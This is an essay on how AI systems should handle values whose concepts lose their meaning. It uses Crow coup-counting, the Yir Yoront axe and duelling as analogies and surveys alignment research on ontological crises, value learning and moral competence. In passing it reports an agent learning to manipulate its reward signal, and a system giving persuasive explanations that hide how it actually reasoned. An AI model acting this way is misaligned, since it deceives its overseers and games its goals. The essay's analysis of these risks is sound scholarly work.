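Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, which stay the same whatever model it uses. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because the programmers want changes in the world, and the signal is only a stand-in that the agent may learn to manipulate. Such an agent would value reports of coups whether or not anyone had counted coup.

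De Blanc's agent gets a better description of a world that hasn't changed, whereas the Crow had an accurate description of a world that then changed. An agent with the Crow's earlier goals and a good model of Montana in 1890 would have no ontological crisis in de Blanc's strict sense. Its utility function would still work, but would return zero for every state the agent could reach. Its builders would still have to decide, as de Blanc's programmers do, which states of the new world should get the value that some states of the old one had.

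### Translating the new model into the old one

De Blanc proposes translating the utility function from the old model, O₀, to the new one, O₁. The programmers look for a map φ that takes each state s of O₁ to the state of O₀ it most resembles, and they give s the utility of that old state, U(φ(s)). The map can also be uncertain, in which case a new state that is equally likely to correspond to either of two old ones gets the average of their utilities.

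De Blanc considered models with a finite number of hidden states. Each time the agent acts, the state changes with certain probabilities, and the agent gets a sensor reading whose probability depends on the new state. A good translation lets either model stand in for the other. To predict what an action will do in the new model, one should be able to translate the current state into the old model with φ, apply the action there, and translate the result back with a second map, ψ. The two models should also lead the agent to expect the same sensor readings. The choice of φ therefore depends only on how the states behave, not on their labels.

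He measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. If Tˣ stands for the effects of action x and A for the sensor readings, the aim is to make this total as small as possible:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + the same terms with the old and new models exchanged

De Blanc tried this on an agent that models its world as a corridor of four squares. The agent can move left or right and can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to be at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. In ten runs from random starting points, de Blanc's program found several maps between the old and new squares that no small change would improve. The best one matched the ends with the ends and split the new middle square almost evenly between the two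 old middle squares. Under this map, the agent's goal was still to be at the right end, as most people would expect.

That agreement makes the corridor a good test of the method, but also an easy case. Bayesian Investor's *Ontological Crises* (2018) observes that descriptions of these crises typically use examples where it seems fairly obvious what people would want.

De Blanc described his method as ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. The method requires the agent to keep the same sensors and possible actions, and it assumes that the two models resemble each other because both describe the same reality. φ has to spread each new state over the old ones, with probabilities that add up to one, so it can't leave a new state unmatched. If an old model of Crow life contained raids, hunts and winter camps, φ would have to translate a day in a federal courtroom into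 some mixture of those.

### Three ways to count coups

An invented example shows what can happen when the old and new worlds differ this much. Suppose an agent learns to value coups from records of 200 events in Crow life before 1880. The records label 120 as coups. In each, a warrior faced an armed enemy from a rival people and made the right movements with a coup stick, and the enemy had to recognise a Crow boundary. None of these three things happened in the other 80.

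The agent now has to choose a policy for a year on the reservation. It can do nothing, it can stage 50 re-enactments of famous coups, or it can help the Crow bring ten lawsuits to win back land. Each lawsuit has a 30 percent chance of success, so the Crow would win three on average. The agent's score depends on which events in the new world it treats as coups:

| Policy | A coup needs all three features | A coup needs the movements | A coup needs a rival to recognise a boundary |
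|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stage 50 re-enactments | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Bring ten land cases | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Under the strict mapping, the agent is indifferent among all three policies, so an accident of its programming could decide what it does. If it interprets its goal in terms of the movements, it will keep paying actors to wave sticks at each other. If it interprets it in terms of the boundary, it will hire lawyers and continue the fight that Plenty Coups and Robert Yellowtail took to Congress.

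The agent can't tell from the old records which mapping is right, because all three label all 200 events correctly. Under Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than under the other. These records therefore leave the odds unchanged, and 200,000 more of the same kind would too. The agent would need cases in which some of the three features are present without the others.

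The agent might hedge by giving each mapping a probability of one third. Re-enactments would then score 50/3, or about 17, and lawsuits 3/3, or 1. The lawsuits would score higher only if the agent considered the boundary mapping more than about 17 times as likely as the movement mapping. Re-enactments score higher mainly because they are easy to repeat. The comparison also assumes that one re-enactment is worth as much on the movement mapping as one legal victory is on the boundary mapping, which nothing in the records supports.

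De Blanc's criterion would select one of the mappings, but for a poor reason, because the result would depend on the agent's sensors. Suppose the only sensor is a camera that detects the movements of a coup stick. The part of the criterion that compares sensor readings would then match re-enactments with coups and courtroom victories with ordinary days. If the sensor instead detected whether rivals kept off Crow land, the criterion would favour the lawsuits. Whoever chose the sensor would probably not notice that they had also chosen the mapping.

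Real Crow records would help a little to distinguish between the features, but they would not favour the lawsuits. The Crow honoured cutting loose a tethered horse, which marked no boundary, so this example counts against the third mapping. Engineers could repair the mapping by saying that a coup makes a rival people respect the Crow, but they would be choosing that repair because they already liked the conclusion it led to.

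*Natural Latents* (2025) helps explain why the concept worked so well before. It gives mathematical conditions under which a concept is guaranteed to translate between two different models of the same world. Roughly, separate parts of the world must each be enough to determine whether the concept applies, and once an observer knows whether it applies, learning about one part must give no further information about the others. The invented records meet these conditions. Anyone could have recognised a coup from just the enemy, the movements or the boundary, so observers with different ideas about war would have agreed on every case. On the reservation, the three signs give different answers, so a translation has no single answer to preserve.

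### Finding what plays the old role

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, an essay by the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposes that when X turns out to consist of Y, Y should by default take over X's role in the utility function. Yudkowsky imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. He recommends that they accept this and go on valuing heat, rather than despair because there is "really" no such thing. One way to find what should replace X is to ask what people would have valued if they had grown up knowing the truth and nobody had suggested that they panic about it.

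Yudkowsky admits that the rule can leave choices open. If people had valued the heat of fires and the heat of chilli peppers as one thing, they would have to decide whether both should keep their value. Suppose instead that people had come to value "caloric", the fluid that scientists once wrongly thought heat was. He thinks they should go back to the feelings about warmth that they had before the theory and start again from there, rather than look for the nearest thing to caloric, which might be electricity. He also concedes that an agent could stop caring about warmth without being inconsistent, so consistency alone can't justify the rescue.

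The rule works for heat because warm water was still warm after scientists found out what heat consisted of. Nobody found that coups consisted of something else that was still happening in 1890. Going back to earlier feelings is possible, since the Crow presumably admired people who took risks for them before they had any particular rule about horses and guns. But Yudkowsky recommends this where a theory rested on a factual mistake, and the rules for coups didn't. Admiration for risk-taking is also so general that it would apply to a firefighter in Chicago, so it would preserve little of what made a coup specifically Crow.

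Arbital also considers letting one person look at the outcome of a rescue and reject it if it is horrifying. The essay then raises the objection that the ancient Greeks might have been horrified to see later people think so little of a glorious death in battle.

The computer engineer Wei Dai was less confident that a goal can always be rescued. His post *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) describes a household robot that collects spare change. A prankster replaces the robot's model of everyday objects with one based on particle physics. The robot's goal refers to coins, but the new model contains only particles, so the program crashes.

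People keep functioning after they learn physics, and Wei Dai thinks this is because they never fully replace their old model of the world. They still divide it into themselves, other people and inanimate matter, and use physics only when they need a better prediction, so they have never had to say exactly which movements of particles amount to pain. He doubts that this approach will be enough if people make many copies of themselves or merge their minds.

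LessWrong's *ontological crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith as a clear human example. Wei Dai considers it a mild one at most, because everything else in the believer's world stays the same. By that standard the Crow had no crisis, since their world still contained themselves, other people and horses. Wei Dai's standard measures how much a person's picture of the world has changed, and that picture can change very little even when the person has lost most of what they lived for.

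Wei Dai also suggested that there may be no principled way to translate human values into a true model of the world, in which case nihilism might be a reasonable response. A reader replied that the problem has too many solutions rather than too few. The coup example supports this reply, since three translations fit the data perfectly, but an engineer still has to choose which one to install.

### Learning the concept along with the value

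Engineers rarely write a utility function by hand. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system watches what a person does and infers which rewards would make that behaviour sensible. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can fail when the system misjudges how the person understands her situation.

In their example, Alice wants coffee and much prefers a family bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only by cutting through an unlocked building. She doesn't know that any of the buildings are unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows about the shortcut will conclude she prefers fast food.

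Standard methods make that assumption. They estimate the reward R from an observed path ζ by P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) P(R), and they calculate P(ζ | R) as if the person planned with the true rules of the world, T. Rane and colleagues add the person's simplified picture of those rules, T̃, which they call a construal, and infer both together:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃)

They also give an upper limit on how much an observer can lose by ignoring construals. This limit is proportional to the largest difference between T and T̃, and to γ/(1−γ)², where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the planner cares about later rewards. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the limit 110 times as high, so mistakes about concepts could matter most for people who plan far ahead.

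The researchers tested the idea with simulated walkers on three grids. Blocks of squares stood in the way, but walkers could pass through lighter squares called notches. Some walkers treated every block as solid. In the hardest scenario, one of these walkers preferred a pink goal but could reach it on only one grid, so it went to a yellow goal on the other two. A system that inferred only rewards concluded with confidence that the walker preferred yellow. A system that also inferred construals correctly concluded that it preferred pink.

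A hundred people then watched the same paths. In the hardest scenario, 70 percent correctly said that the walker preferred pink, and at least 98 percent were right in each of the other three. Their judgments correlated at 0.97 with the joint system's and 0.76 with the rewards-only system's, but across only four scenarios. Rane and colleagues also decided in advance what a walker might fail to understand, and they acknowledge that this would not work in real life, where the possibilities are countless.

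Alice's problem is also easier to solve than the Crow's because the bakery is still open, and an observer who works out what she doesn't know can tell her about the unlocked door. A system that had learned Crow concepts perfectly would know what a coup was, but it would also know that no policy could produce one (the column of zeros). A system can learn from people's concepts what they have lost, but not what should replace it.

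### A system that changes what its goal is about

The government and the buffalo hunters ended the conditions that counting coup depended on. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that AI systems will themselves end the conditions their own goals depend on. In AI research, the frame problem is how a system can tell what an action changes and what it leaves alone. Spizzirri's "extended frame problem" is that any fixed encoding of values will fit badly with the new situations the system itself creates.

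Spizzirri gives two examples. In the first, engineers train a system to be transparent, which at the time means explaining its reasoning clearly. The system becomes able to give clear and convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer, so "transparency" splits into two ideas that nobody had needed to separate. In the second, engineers train an assistant to get users' consent, meaning their explicit approval. Users grow attached to it and approve things they would otherwise have refused. He thinks retraining on new preferences won't solve this, because people will express those preferences in the old vocabulary.

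His examples are less new than he suggests. People have always known that someone can give a persuasive reason that isn't their real one, and courts have long set aside gifts to someone who exploited the giver's trust. The old words already covered these cases, but the engineers had trained the system on a simplified version of what they meant, much as the agent in the coup example might settle for the movements.

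A stronger example would be a system that helps its users earn a living and gets so good at their work that nobody will pay a person to do it. The system followed its instructions correctly, but by doing so for everyone it eliminated the livelihoods it was meant to support. The values themselves may also shift, which Großmann (2026) calls "performative target shift" in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*.

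Spizzirri traces the problem to what he calls closure, the moment when a specification stops updating. He says that retraining at intervals "replaces one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot". He would prefer systems whose values keep forming through their interactions with people, though he says it is an open question whether anyone can build them. How much the intervals matter depends on how fast life changes. The Seneca took years to accept that a man could respectably use a plough, so a system retrained every year would have kept up with them.

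### What the ants would have wanted

Frequent updates help only if people can understand what they are updating the system about. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer considers AI that is as far beyond people as people are beyond ants. Nobody can give examples of options that humans could never think of, so he imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with ant interests, "by the ants' own concepts", and that seven of these humans write memoirs.

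The first human builds bridges for his colony and spears anteaters. When a disease kills the ants, he carries on as before, because none of his tasks involves disease. In the second memoir, people get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on vast farms and release them next to the colonies. The ants would think this worse than having no humans at all, but they cannot understand what an anteater farm is.

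Later memoirs add safeguards. In the fifth, people may study whatever they like but may only do things that ants would recognise. They can lead an infected ant away from the colony, but they can't develop an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse. In the sixth, the Ant Hill is sacred and nobody may alter it. People fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect the ants, who never leave Earth because an ant hill in space would need a different design.

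The last memoir describes a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, which tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what people do. It decides that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light, although its members disagree. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has a meaningful answer, since ants that could understand space travel would no longer be much like ants. He suggests that aligning a superintelligent AI may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that nobody could do it really well without also solving every other problem in philosophy.

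The anteater farms resemble the re-enactments, since both produce more and more of something that has lost its point. But the analogy leaves out the Crow's ability to discuss their new situation, which mattered most for them. They argued with senators, hired out their young men on their own terms and decided for themselves which later deeds counted as coups. Conitzer considers whether people, with a lot of effort and some help from AI, could always understand enough to take part in the decisions, but he sees no grounds for confidence that they could. When AI takes over accounting or translation, though, people plainly can understand the choices, so the ant analogy fits poorly.

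### Can language models extend a concept?

The main reply is that people don't learn concepts from formulas, and neither do today's AI systems. A child learns what courage is by hearing which acts people call brave and why, and can later argue about new cases. Language models also learn from how people use words, including centuries of argument about hard cases. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that human values are too complex and too rarely put into words to capture in a utility function. *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2024) goes further, arguing that robust alignment requires communication in language, because that is how people align their values with one another.

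The coup example looks less hopeless from this point of view. Its agent had only 200 labels, while a language model can also read Plenty Coups's account of why coups mattered, and Joseph Gone's essay about the "modern-day coups" of a leader who won compensation for stolen land. The reasons given in such texts can favour one mapping over others even when the labels fit them all.

Some recent evidence supports the reply. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined models' internal activity and found that they distinguish different kinds of moral concern much as people do, and that they learn this from ordinary text before any special training. *MoralReason* (2025) trained models to reason as utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, or as deontologists, who judge acts by duties. It used 680 ambiguous scenarios. On scenarios outside the training data, the models'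 scores for following the framework rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology. However, these were new cases for established theories, and the world the theories applied to hadn't changed.

Other results are less encouraging. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) first gave six models 12 moral scenarios from published research. They had 590 people compare the models' answers with each other and with the best answers from a group of ordinary people. All six models did at least as well as the human answers on each of five skills, such as spotting which facts mattered morally. But the models might have seen the scenarios in training, and the scenarios' writers had already left out most irrelevant facts.

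MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* also reports a second experiment, in which the researchers wrote new scenarios and buried the important facts among unimportant ones. Several models now did significantly worse than people at spotting what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.35 below the human answers, after scoring 0.14 above them in the first experiment. On the researchers' scale, this means judges would prefer its answer to a person's about 41 percent of the time, down from about 53 percent.

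Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are much more capable, so the drop may have disappeared. Low scores can also reflect the test's design. RIET Lab asked twelve leading models to apply moral principles to cases and found that much of their poor performance came from the required output format and the task's framing. But greater capability doesn't guarantee that a model will judge as people do. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of people and found that the more capable models differed more from the people.

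One difficulty is that a model can give the right answer for the wrong reason. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), a paper in *Nature* by researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities, calls for tests that models can't have seen. According to UAB Reporter (2026), one of the paper's examples concerns artificial insemination that makes a man both a father and a half-brother. A model might condemn the arrangement because it sounds like incest, even though nobody has slept with a relative and most of the usual reasons against incest don't apply. Joshua May, a co-author, doesn't think current systems have moral competence but says future ones might.

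None of these studies tests a concept after the conditions for applying it have ended. Researchers could do so by training a model only on texts from before a practice collapsed, asking it which later deeds should count under the old concept, and comparing its answers with what the people decided. The Crow would be a good case, because Joe Medicine Crow's elders judged his deeds in the Second World War by the old rules.

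Spizzirri also objects to relying on language models because they lose what they learn in one conversation when the next one starts. Developers can get around much of this by storing people's new judgments and giving them to the model each time. The harder problem would remain even if a model's memory and judgment were excellent. Such a model might have predicted that the Crow would honour Nina Sanders for her exhibition, and explained why better than most people could. But she had counted coups because a Crow leader said so in front of other Crow, and the model's prediction would have been only a good guess about what they would say.

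## What should an aligned system protect?

Only the Crow could decide whether Nina Sanders had counted coups, and it took them a century of wars, ceremonies and stories to be able to do so. An AI system serving a people during such a change can't wait a century to act, so it needs something to protect in the meantime. Writers have proposed four things: the practices that exist now, the basic goods those practices supply, people's ability to revise their concepts together, and the range of futures still open to them.

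### Existing practices

The Point's editors want people to keep using concepts such as merit and authenticity while they still have them. They think people should insist that humans make certain personal, political and professional decisions. They also want places where people can read, write and talk without AI, such as a centre that runs technology-free reading groups in the Catskill Mountains. The poet Dan Chiasson has suggested that college classes could become "intentional communities, like communes or religious orders".

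The editors want people to practise the concepts in these places and go on using them everywhere else, not to treat the places as refuges for scholars. They admire Plenty Coups but doubt that radical hope would be enough this time. The Crow lost one set of ethical concepts, but the editors fear that merging people with machines, as some technologists hope to do, would take away the imagination and practical reasoning people need to share any ethical concepts at all.

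Crow history supports part of this answer. The Crow could extend the concept of a coup because they had kept telling the stories, holding the ceremonies and honouring their soldiers. Reviving a practice after everyone who knew it has died is also much harder than keeping it going. A system that can't tell which practices people will need later might therefore reasonably try to preserve all of them.

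Protecting a practice becomes a problem once the conditions for it have gone. Suppose a system tried to save the coopers' guild after the factory opened. It could pay brewers to buy handmade barrels and pay boys to become apprentices. But the guild would in effect be a museum of its old customs, because the coopers would only be going through the motions and would know that the brewers were humouring them.

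The editors' proposals mostly avoid this, because people who join a reading group want to read. But a reading group can't restore a translator's lost clients. The editors also choose examples that nearly everyone values, such as love letters and education, whereas a system that protected practices simply because they existed would also have protected duelling in 1829.

### Basic goods

A Crow warrior who counted coup gained respect, companions and some safety for his family. If people want goods like these whatever their way of life, a system could protect the goods and let concepts such as counting coup change.

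The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has drawn up the best-known list. In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), she names ten things that a person must be able to do or have in order to live with dignity:

- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- the use of the senses, imagination and thought
- emotional attachments
- practical reason
- affiliation, which includes being treated with respect
- a relationship with other species
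- play
- control over one's political and material environment

She thinks governments should bring everyone up to a minimum level of all ten, and that plenty of one can't make up for too little of another. She lists capabilities rather than results, so a fasting monk has the capability for nourishment but a starving man doesn't. She once called her approach a "thick vague" theory of the good. It covers many sides of life but leaves the details to each society. "Play", for example, would still apply if today's games disappeared.

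Nussbaum's list includes practical reason, the ability to form an idea of a good life and plan one's own life by it. The Crow could have lacked this even on a well-run reservation that supplied food, doctors and company. Pretty Shield was describing this lack when she said that she was trying to live a life she did not understand. So the list includes what the Crow lost, but not how to restore it. A system can't deliver an idea of a good life in the way it can deliver food and medicine. Engineers who worked from the list would probably make most progress on health and safety, and people might end up comfortable but without purpose.

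In 2004, the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a different way to find what underlies current concepts. Under his "coherent extrapolated volition", an AI system would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act only where the answers for different people agreed. The attraction is that nobody has to write down the right values in today's vocabulary. A system extrapolating the wishes of British gentlemen in 1800 might have found that they would have wanted duelling to end if they had known more and reflected further.

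Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that a system that watches what people do and simulates what they might want treats them as black boxes. Nobody can inspect the result or trace a bad decision to its source.

Conceptual loss adds another difficulty. The Crow came to their answer about museum exhibitions by living through particular events, and other events might have led them to a different one. Their wishes in 1880 did not already contain the answer. A system could simulate many possible histories of the Crow and find that they led to different answers. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the system would then not act, which is safe but leaves the Crow's situation unchanged.

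### The ability to revise concepts

Other writers would protect the process by which people work out what they value. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that an AI system can follow its operator's wishes perfectly and still do harm if the operator's goals are bad for everyone else. They therefore propose full-stack alignment, which means aligning AI systems and institutions with people's values at the same time. In their example, someone joins a social network for meaningful connection. The network's software measures this as engagement, the company reports it as daily active users, and investors see it as quarterly revenue.

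They put much of the blame on how engineers represent values. Preference data show what people chose but not why, so a woman who puts her career before her family looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or under pressure. Written principles can be just as unclear. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a system told only to "be helpful" could give them to her so that she passes, or refuse so that she learns.

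Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which restrict what counts as a value just as grammar restricts what counts as a sentence. A model might admit only criteria that people consider part of living well, or only norms that some community actually follows. It might also require a value to hold up from several points of view, or to improve on an earlier one. These restrictions don't specify which values people should hold.

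In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, Joe Edelman gave a rough test for telling values from tastes, which is whether a person could want a wiser version of what she has. A manager who is new to hiring might be glad to learn from someone who judges candidates better, so in Edelman's terms she has a value. Liking vanilla is a taste, because someone who likes it doesn't want a teacher to give her a wiser taste in ice cream.

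#### How the researchers record a value

Klingefjord and colleagues had already built a working version of one thick model. They define a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing, where paying attention to them is itself part of living well. Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend might check whether it is open and whether it suits an intimate conversation. Only the second counts as a value, because it reflects what she cherishes about the friendship.

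The definition makes vague words more exact. Three people may all say they value honesty, but one attends to how strong her evidence is, another to how a listener might misunderstand him, and the third to whether the words feel true as she speaks. The researchers treat these as three values and record each on a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of what the person attends to.

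A chatbot running on the language model GPT-4 produces the cards by interviewing people about a difficult question someone might ask an AI. If a person answers with a slogan, the chatbot asks about a time they acted on it and what they noticed. GPT-4 then writes short stories in which a character moves from one participant's value to another's, and participants say whether the character became wiser.

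When most of the people asked agree that value v₂ is wiser than value v₁ in context c, the researchers record the triple (c, v₁, v₂). "Wiser" means that someone who has learned to choose by v₂ no longer needs v₁ in that context, because v₂ makes clear what was important about v₁ or balances it with something else that matters. The triples form a network called a moral graph. The researchers rank the values in it with PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages. A value scores highly if people consider it wiser than other values that score highly.

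#### The trial

The researchers tried this on 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and politics. Each chose one of three questions, from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, or someone asking what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97 percent ended up with a values card. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 links, and the judgments of wisdom formed only one small loop.

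About 89 percent of participants felt the process represented them well, and 89 percent thought their own value had ended up in a fair place, even though others had often judged another value wiser. The researchers also ran two groups on Pol.is, a platform where people vote on one another's statements. An earlier project had used that method to write principles for an AI, producing statements such as "The AI should be fun." The moral graph scored higher than Pol.is on every relevant survey question.

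The evidence that the graph identifies wisdom is weaker than the evidence that people like it. In 60 of the interviews, participants said they had had or considered an abortion, and their most common value was "Informed Autonomy". That value rose in the PageRank ranking as the researchers added more people's judgments. They take this as a sign that the process can identify experience without anyone naming the experts in advance. But only 22 percent of the 60, about 13 people, expressed that value.

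The stories are a larger problem. The researchers had GPT-4 write them so that each change would look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and participants may have been responding partly to good storytelling. The researchers acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the results. They could test this by writing a story in each direction, from v₁ to v₂ and from v₂ to v₁, and seeing whether people still agreed on which value was wiser.

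The researchers also tested whether values carry over to new situations. Participants chose values from other questions 38.3 percent of the time and values from their own question 38.2 percent of the time. This is limited evidence that values carry over, because the software had already picked out values similar to each participant's own, and all three questions came from the same society at the same time. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that a moral graph may do poorly in situations very different from any that people have faced, and Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

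#### Could a moral graph cope with conceptual loss?

A values card can become obsolete, just as a concept can. A Crow warrior's card might have listed chances to strike an armed enemy first, signs that the enemy was giving ground, and which of his companions were watching. On the reservation, he would have had none of these to attend to.

A moral graph does let people respond by adding new cards and judgments. Plenty Coups might have contributed a card about listening as the chickadee listens, and other Crow could have judged whether a man who moved from the warrior's card to this one had become wiser.

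But the graph might also record a loss as a gain. A man who stopped choosing by coups because he had no enemies left might sincerely describe the change as growing up. By the researchers' definition, he became wiser only if his new value clarifies what mattered in the old one or balances it with something else. Someone who reads a short story about him can't easily check that, and his neighbours could judge it much better, so the choice of voters matters a great deal.

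#### Values that resist measurement

In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) doubts that engineers should formalise values at all. She questions three common assumptions: that engineers can infer values from behaviour and express them as numbers, that the numbers capture what matters, and that a precisely defined value is a good thing to optimise.

Her best example against inferring values from behaviour is the Balinese cockfight, which the anthropologist Clifford Geertz made famous. Men bet a large part of a year's income, at even odds, on a bird that was clearly going to lose. They did it to support their allies and save face, but a system that learned from the bets alone might conclude that they were bad at gambling. She also points out that historical data show what people expressed under conditions that may no longer exist, which is also the problem with the old Crow records.

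She borrows the political scientist James Scott's account of German forestry to show how a measure can miss what matters. Eighteenth-century foresters replanted their forests in neat rows to produce more timber. This worked for a long time, but they had also removed the undergrowth. Generations later, the soil was poor and the trees were dying.

Her argument against optimising is less convincing. She says that optimising assumes more is always better, whereas courage, for example, means responding well to danger rather than taking the greatest possible risk. But engineers can easily design a system to aim for a middle amount, as a thermostat does. They would find it harder to specify in advance the right amount of courage for when the dangers have changed, as they did for the Crow.

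Schmer-Galunder wants communities to have more authority over how others interpret their values, protection for what resists optimisation, and accountability to later generations. She offers these as a change of direction rather than a design, and asks which systems would leave room for values to remain "living, contested, and genuinely human". Edelman and colleagues would probably accept that aim, but they think systems need a formal model of values to pursue it. Their paper gives engineers more to build from, though Schmer-Galunder's is a good reason to let people reject what those engineers build.

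### Open options

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity makes itself safe from catastrophe and then debates what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill now treats this as one version of a broader idea. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he describes "viatopia" as a halfway stage at which a society is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. He compares aiming for it to climbing to higher ground when lost in the wilderness. In *why viatopia is important*, he says it would probably have very little risk of human extinction or similar catastrophe, room for many moral views, many futures still open, and careful reflection behind major decisions.

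MacAskill bases his proposal on John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which people have reason to want whatever else they want. A society's equivalents might include material abundance, scientific knowledge and the ability to avoid war, though he stresses that his list is provisional. He rejects planning for a utopia because people who have done so have usually got it badly wrong. He also thinks solving the most urgent problems one at a time won't be enough, since advanced AI may bring many huge problems at once and people will need some way to choose among them.

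This approach fits conceptual loss well because it doesn't require anyone to know which concepts will last. Like radical hope, it aims at a good future that nobody can yet describe. But MacAskill wants to act while many options remain, whereas Plenty Coups had to hope after his people had lost most of theirs.

The goods on such lists may not be as neutral as they look. MacAskill's examples of Rawls's primary goods include free choice of occupation, which wouldn't mean much if AI did all the work. The society MacAskill describes would also encourage people to reflect on their values. If Bernard Williams was right that reflection can destroy ethical knowledge, people might finish a long reflection with fewer thick concepts than they started with.

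Waiting also does harm. While philosophers debate, a language or craft survives only if someone keeps teaching it to children. A Crow boy in 1890 had only one childhood, and it would pass whether or not anyone had settled what a good Crow life should now be. More thought might always turn up a better idea, so people who are very worried about mistakes can always find a reason to delay further.

### Coups, axes and duels

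The differences are easier to see in three cases where the outcome is known. Suppose a capable AI system had been on the Crow reservation in 1890, among the Yir Yoront when the mission opened in 1915, and in London when Wellington fought his duel in 1829. The table shows what it would probably have done in each case.

| What the system protects | Coups on the reservation | The steel axe | The duel |
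|---|---|---|---|
| Existing practices | Stages coups for show | Keeps axes from women and young men | Lets duelling continue |
| Basic goods | Feeds people but can't supply honour | Gives everyone an axe | Tries to stop duels at once |
| Ability to revise concepts | Guards Crow land and councils and lets the Crow decide | Lets the community decide, perhaps at women's expense | Helps gentlemen change their minds, but slowly |
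| Open options | Guards land, language and anything hard to replace | Introduces axes gradually | Could end duels or wait |

Protecting existing practices gives a bad result in every column. On the reservation, the system could only stage the counting of coup or start a real war. On Cape York, it would preserve the older men's standing by making women keep borrowing the tools they used all day. This approach does worst here partly because the system arrives too late or defends something harmful. Stopping the hide hunters in 1870 would have protected Crow practices very well.

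Protecting basic goods works best in the case of the axes. John Taylor found the beliefs and kinship system of the Edward River people largely intact decades later, so a system that just handed out axes would have done less harm than Sharp feared. Protecting basic goods also correctly rules out duelling, which killed people. But duelling was already illegal and continued anyway, and nobody could have predicted from a list of basic goods that a change in gentlemen's idea of honour would end it. On the reservation, better food and medicine would have saved many lives but would not have given a young man a way to make his family proud.

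Protecting people's ability to revise their concepts works best for the Crow. They needed to keep their land and councils, hold their ceremonies without interference, and then decide for themselves what to honour. The British Columbia studies also support this approach, since bands that controlled more of their own affairs had fewer suicides. The approach works less well in the other two cases. If the older Yir Yoront men had spoken for everyone, women might have waited years for their own axes. British gentlemen didn't revise their idea of honour until the 1840s, and men died in duels in the meantime.

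Keeping options open leads to much the same policy for the Crow, because land and language are hard to get back. It gives less guidance on the axe. Introducing axes gradually would have given trading partners time to adjust, but women would have had to keep cutting wood with borrowed stone ones in the meantime. For duelling, the answer depends on what counts as irreversible. Britain could have reversed a ban on duels but not the deaths they caused, so the system should have tried to end duelling quickly. A system that put more weight on careful debate might have let duels continue until the debate was over.

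Yudkowsky's proposal probably gives good answers on the axe and the duel, where people with more knowledge would likely agree. It is least helpful for the Crow, who faced the hardest choice.

The best results therefore come from combining two of the answers. A system could guarantee everyone certain basic goods and leave the rest to the people whose concepts are changing. Yir Yoront women would get axes and gentlemen would stop shooting one another in duels, but only the Crow would decide what counted as a coup.

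The difficulty is deciding who sets the guarantee. Canadian officials could have justified sending Inuit children to English-language schools by citing education, which is on almost anyone's list of basic goods. The guarantee should probably be short, and the people it covers should be able to challenge how others apply it. It should also cover individuals, so that a community's leaders can't drop the claims of its women or its poor. MacAskill's caution would be a useful addition for steps that nobody could undo, such as selling the last of a people's land.

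### What AI developers have written down

AI developers have already had to write down some of what an aligned system should protect. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. Anthropic uses the text in training and treats it as the final authority on what Claude should be like.

On pluralism, the January 2026 version asks Claude to help people on their own terms, to avoid flattening the differences between cultures, and to respect existing institutions and ways of life. On human agency, it asks Claude to respect choices it would not make itself. It also tells Claude not to help anyone seize power illegitimately or weaken the checks and balances that prevent this.

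The text as a whole comes closest to keeping options open, although respect for existing ways of life sounds like The Point's answer. Anthropic hopes to avoid irreversible bets and to help civilisation get into a better position to think about questions like what ethics ultimately is, which it does not try to settle itself.

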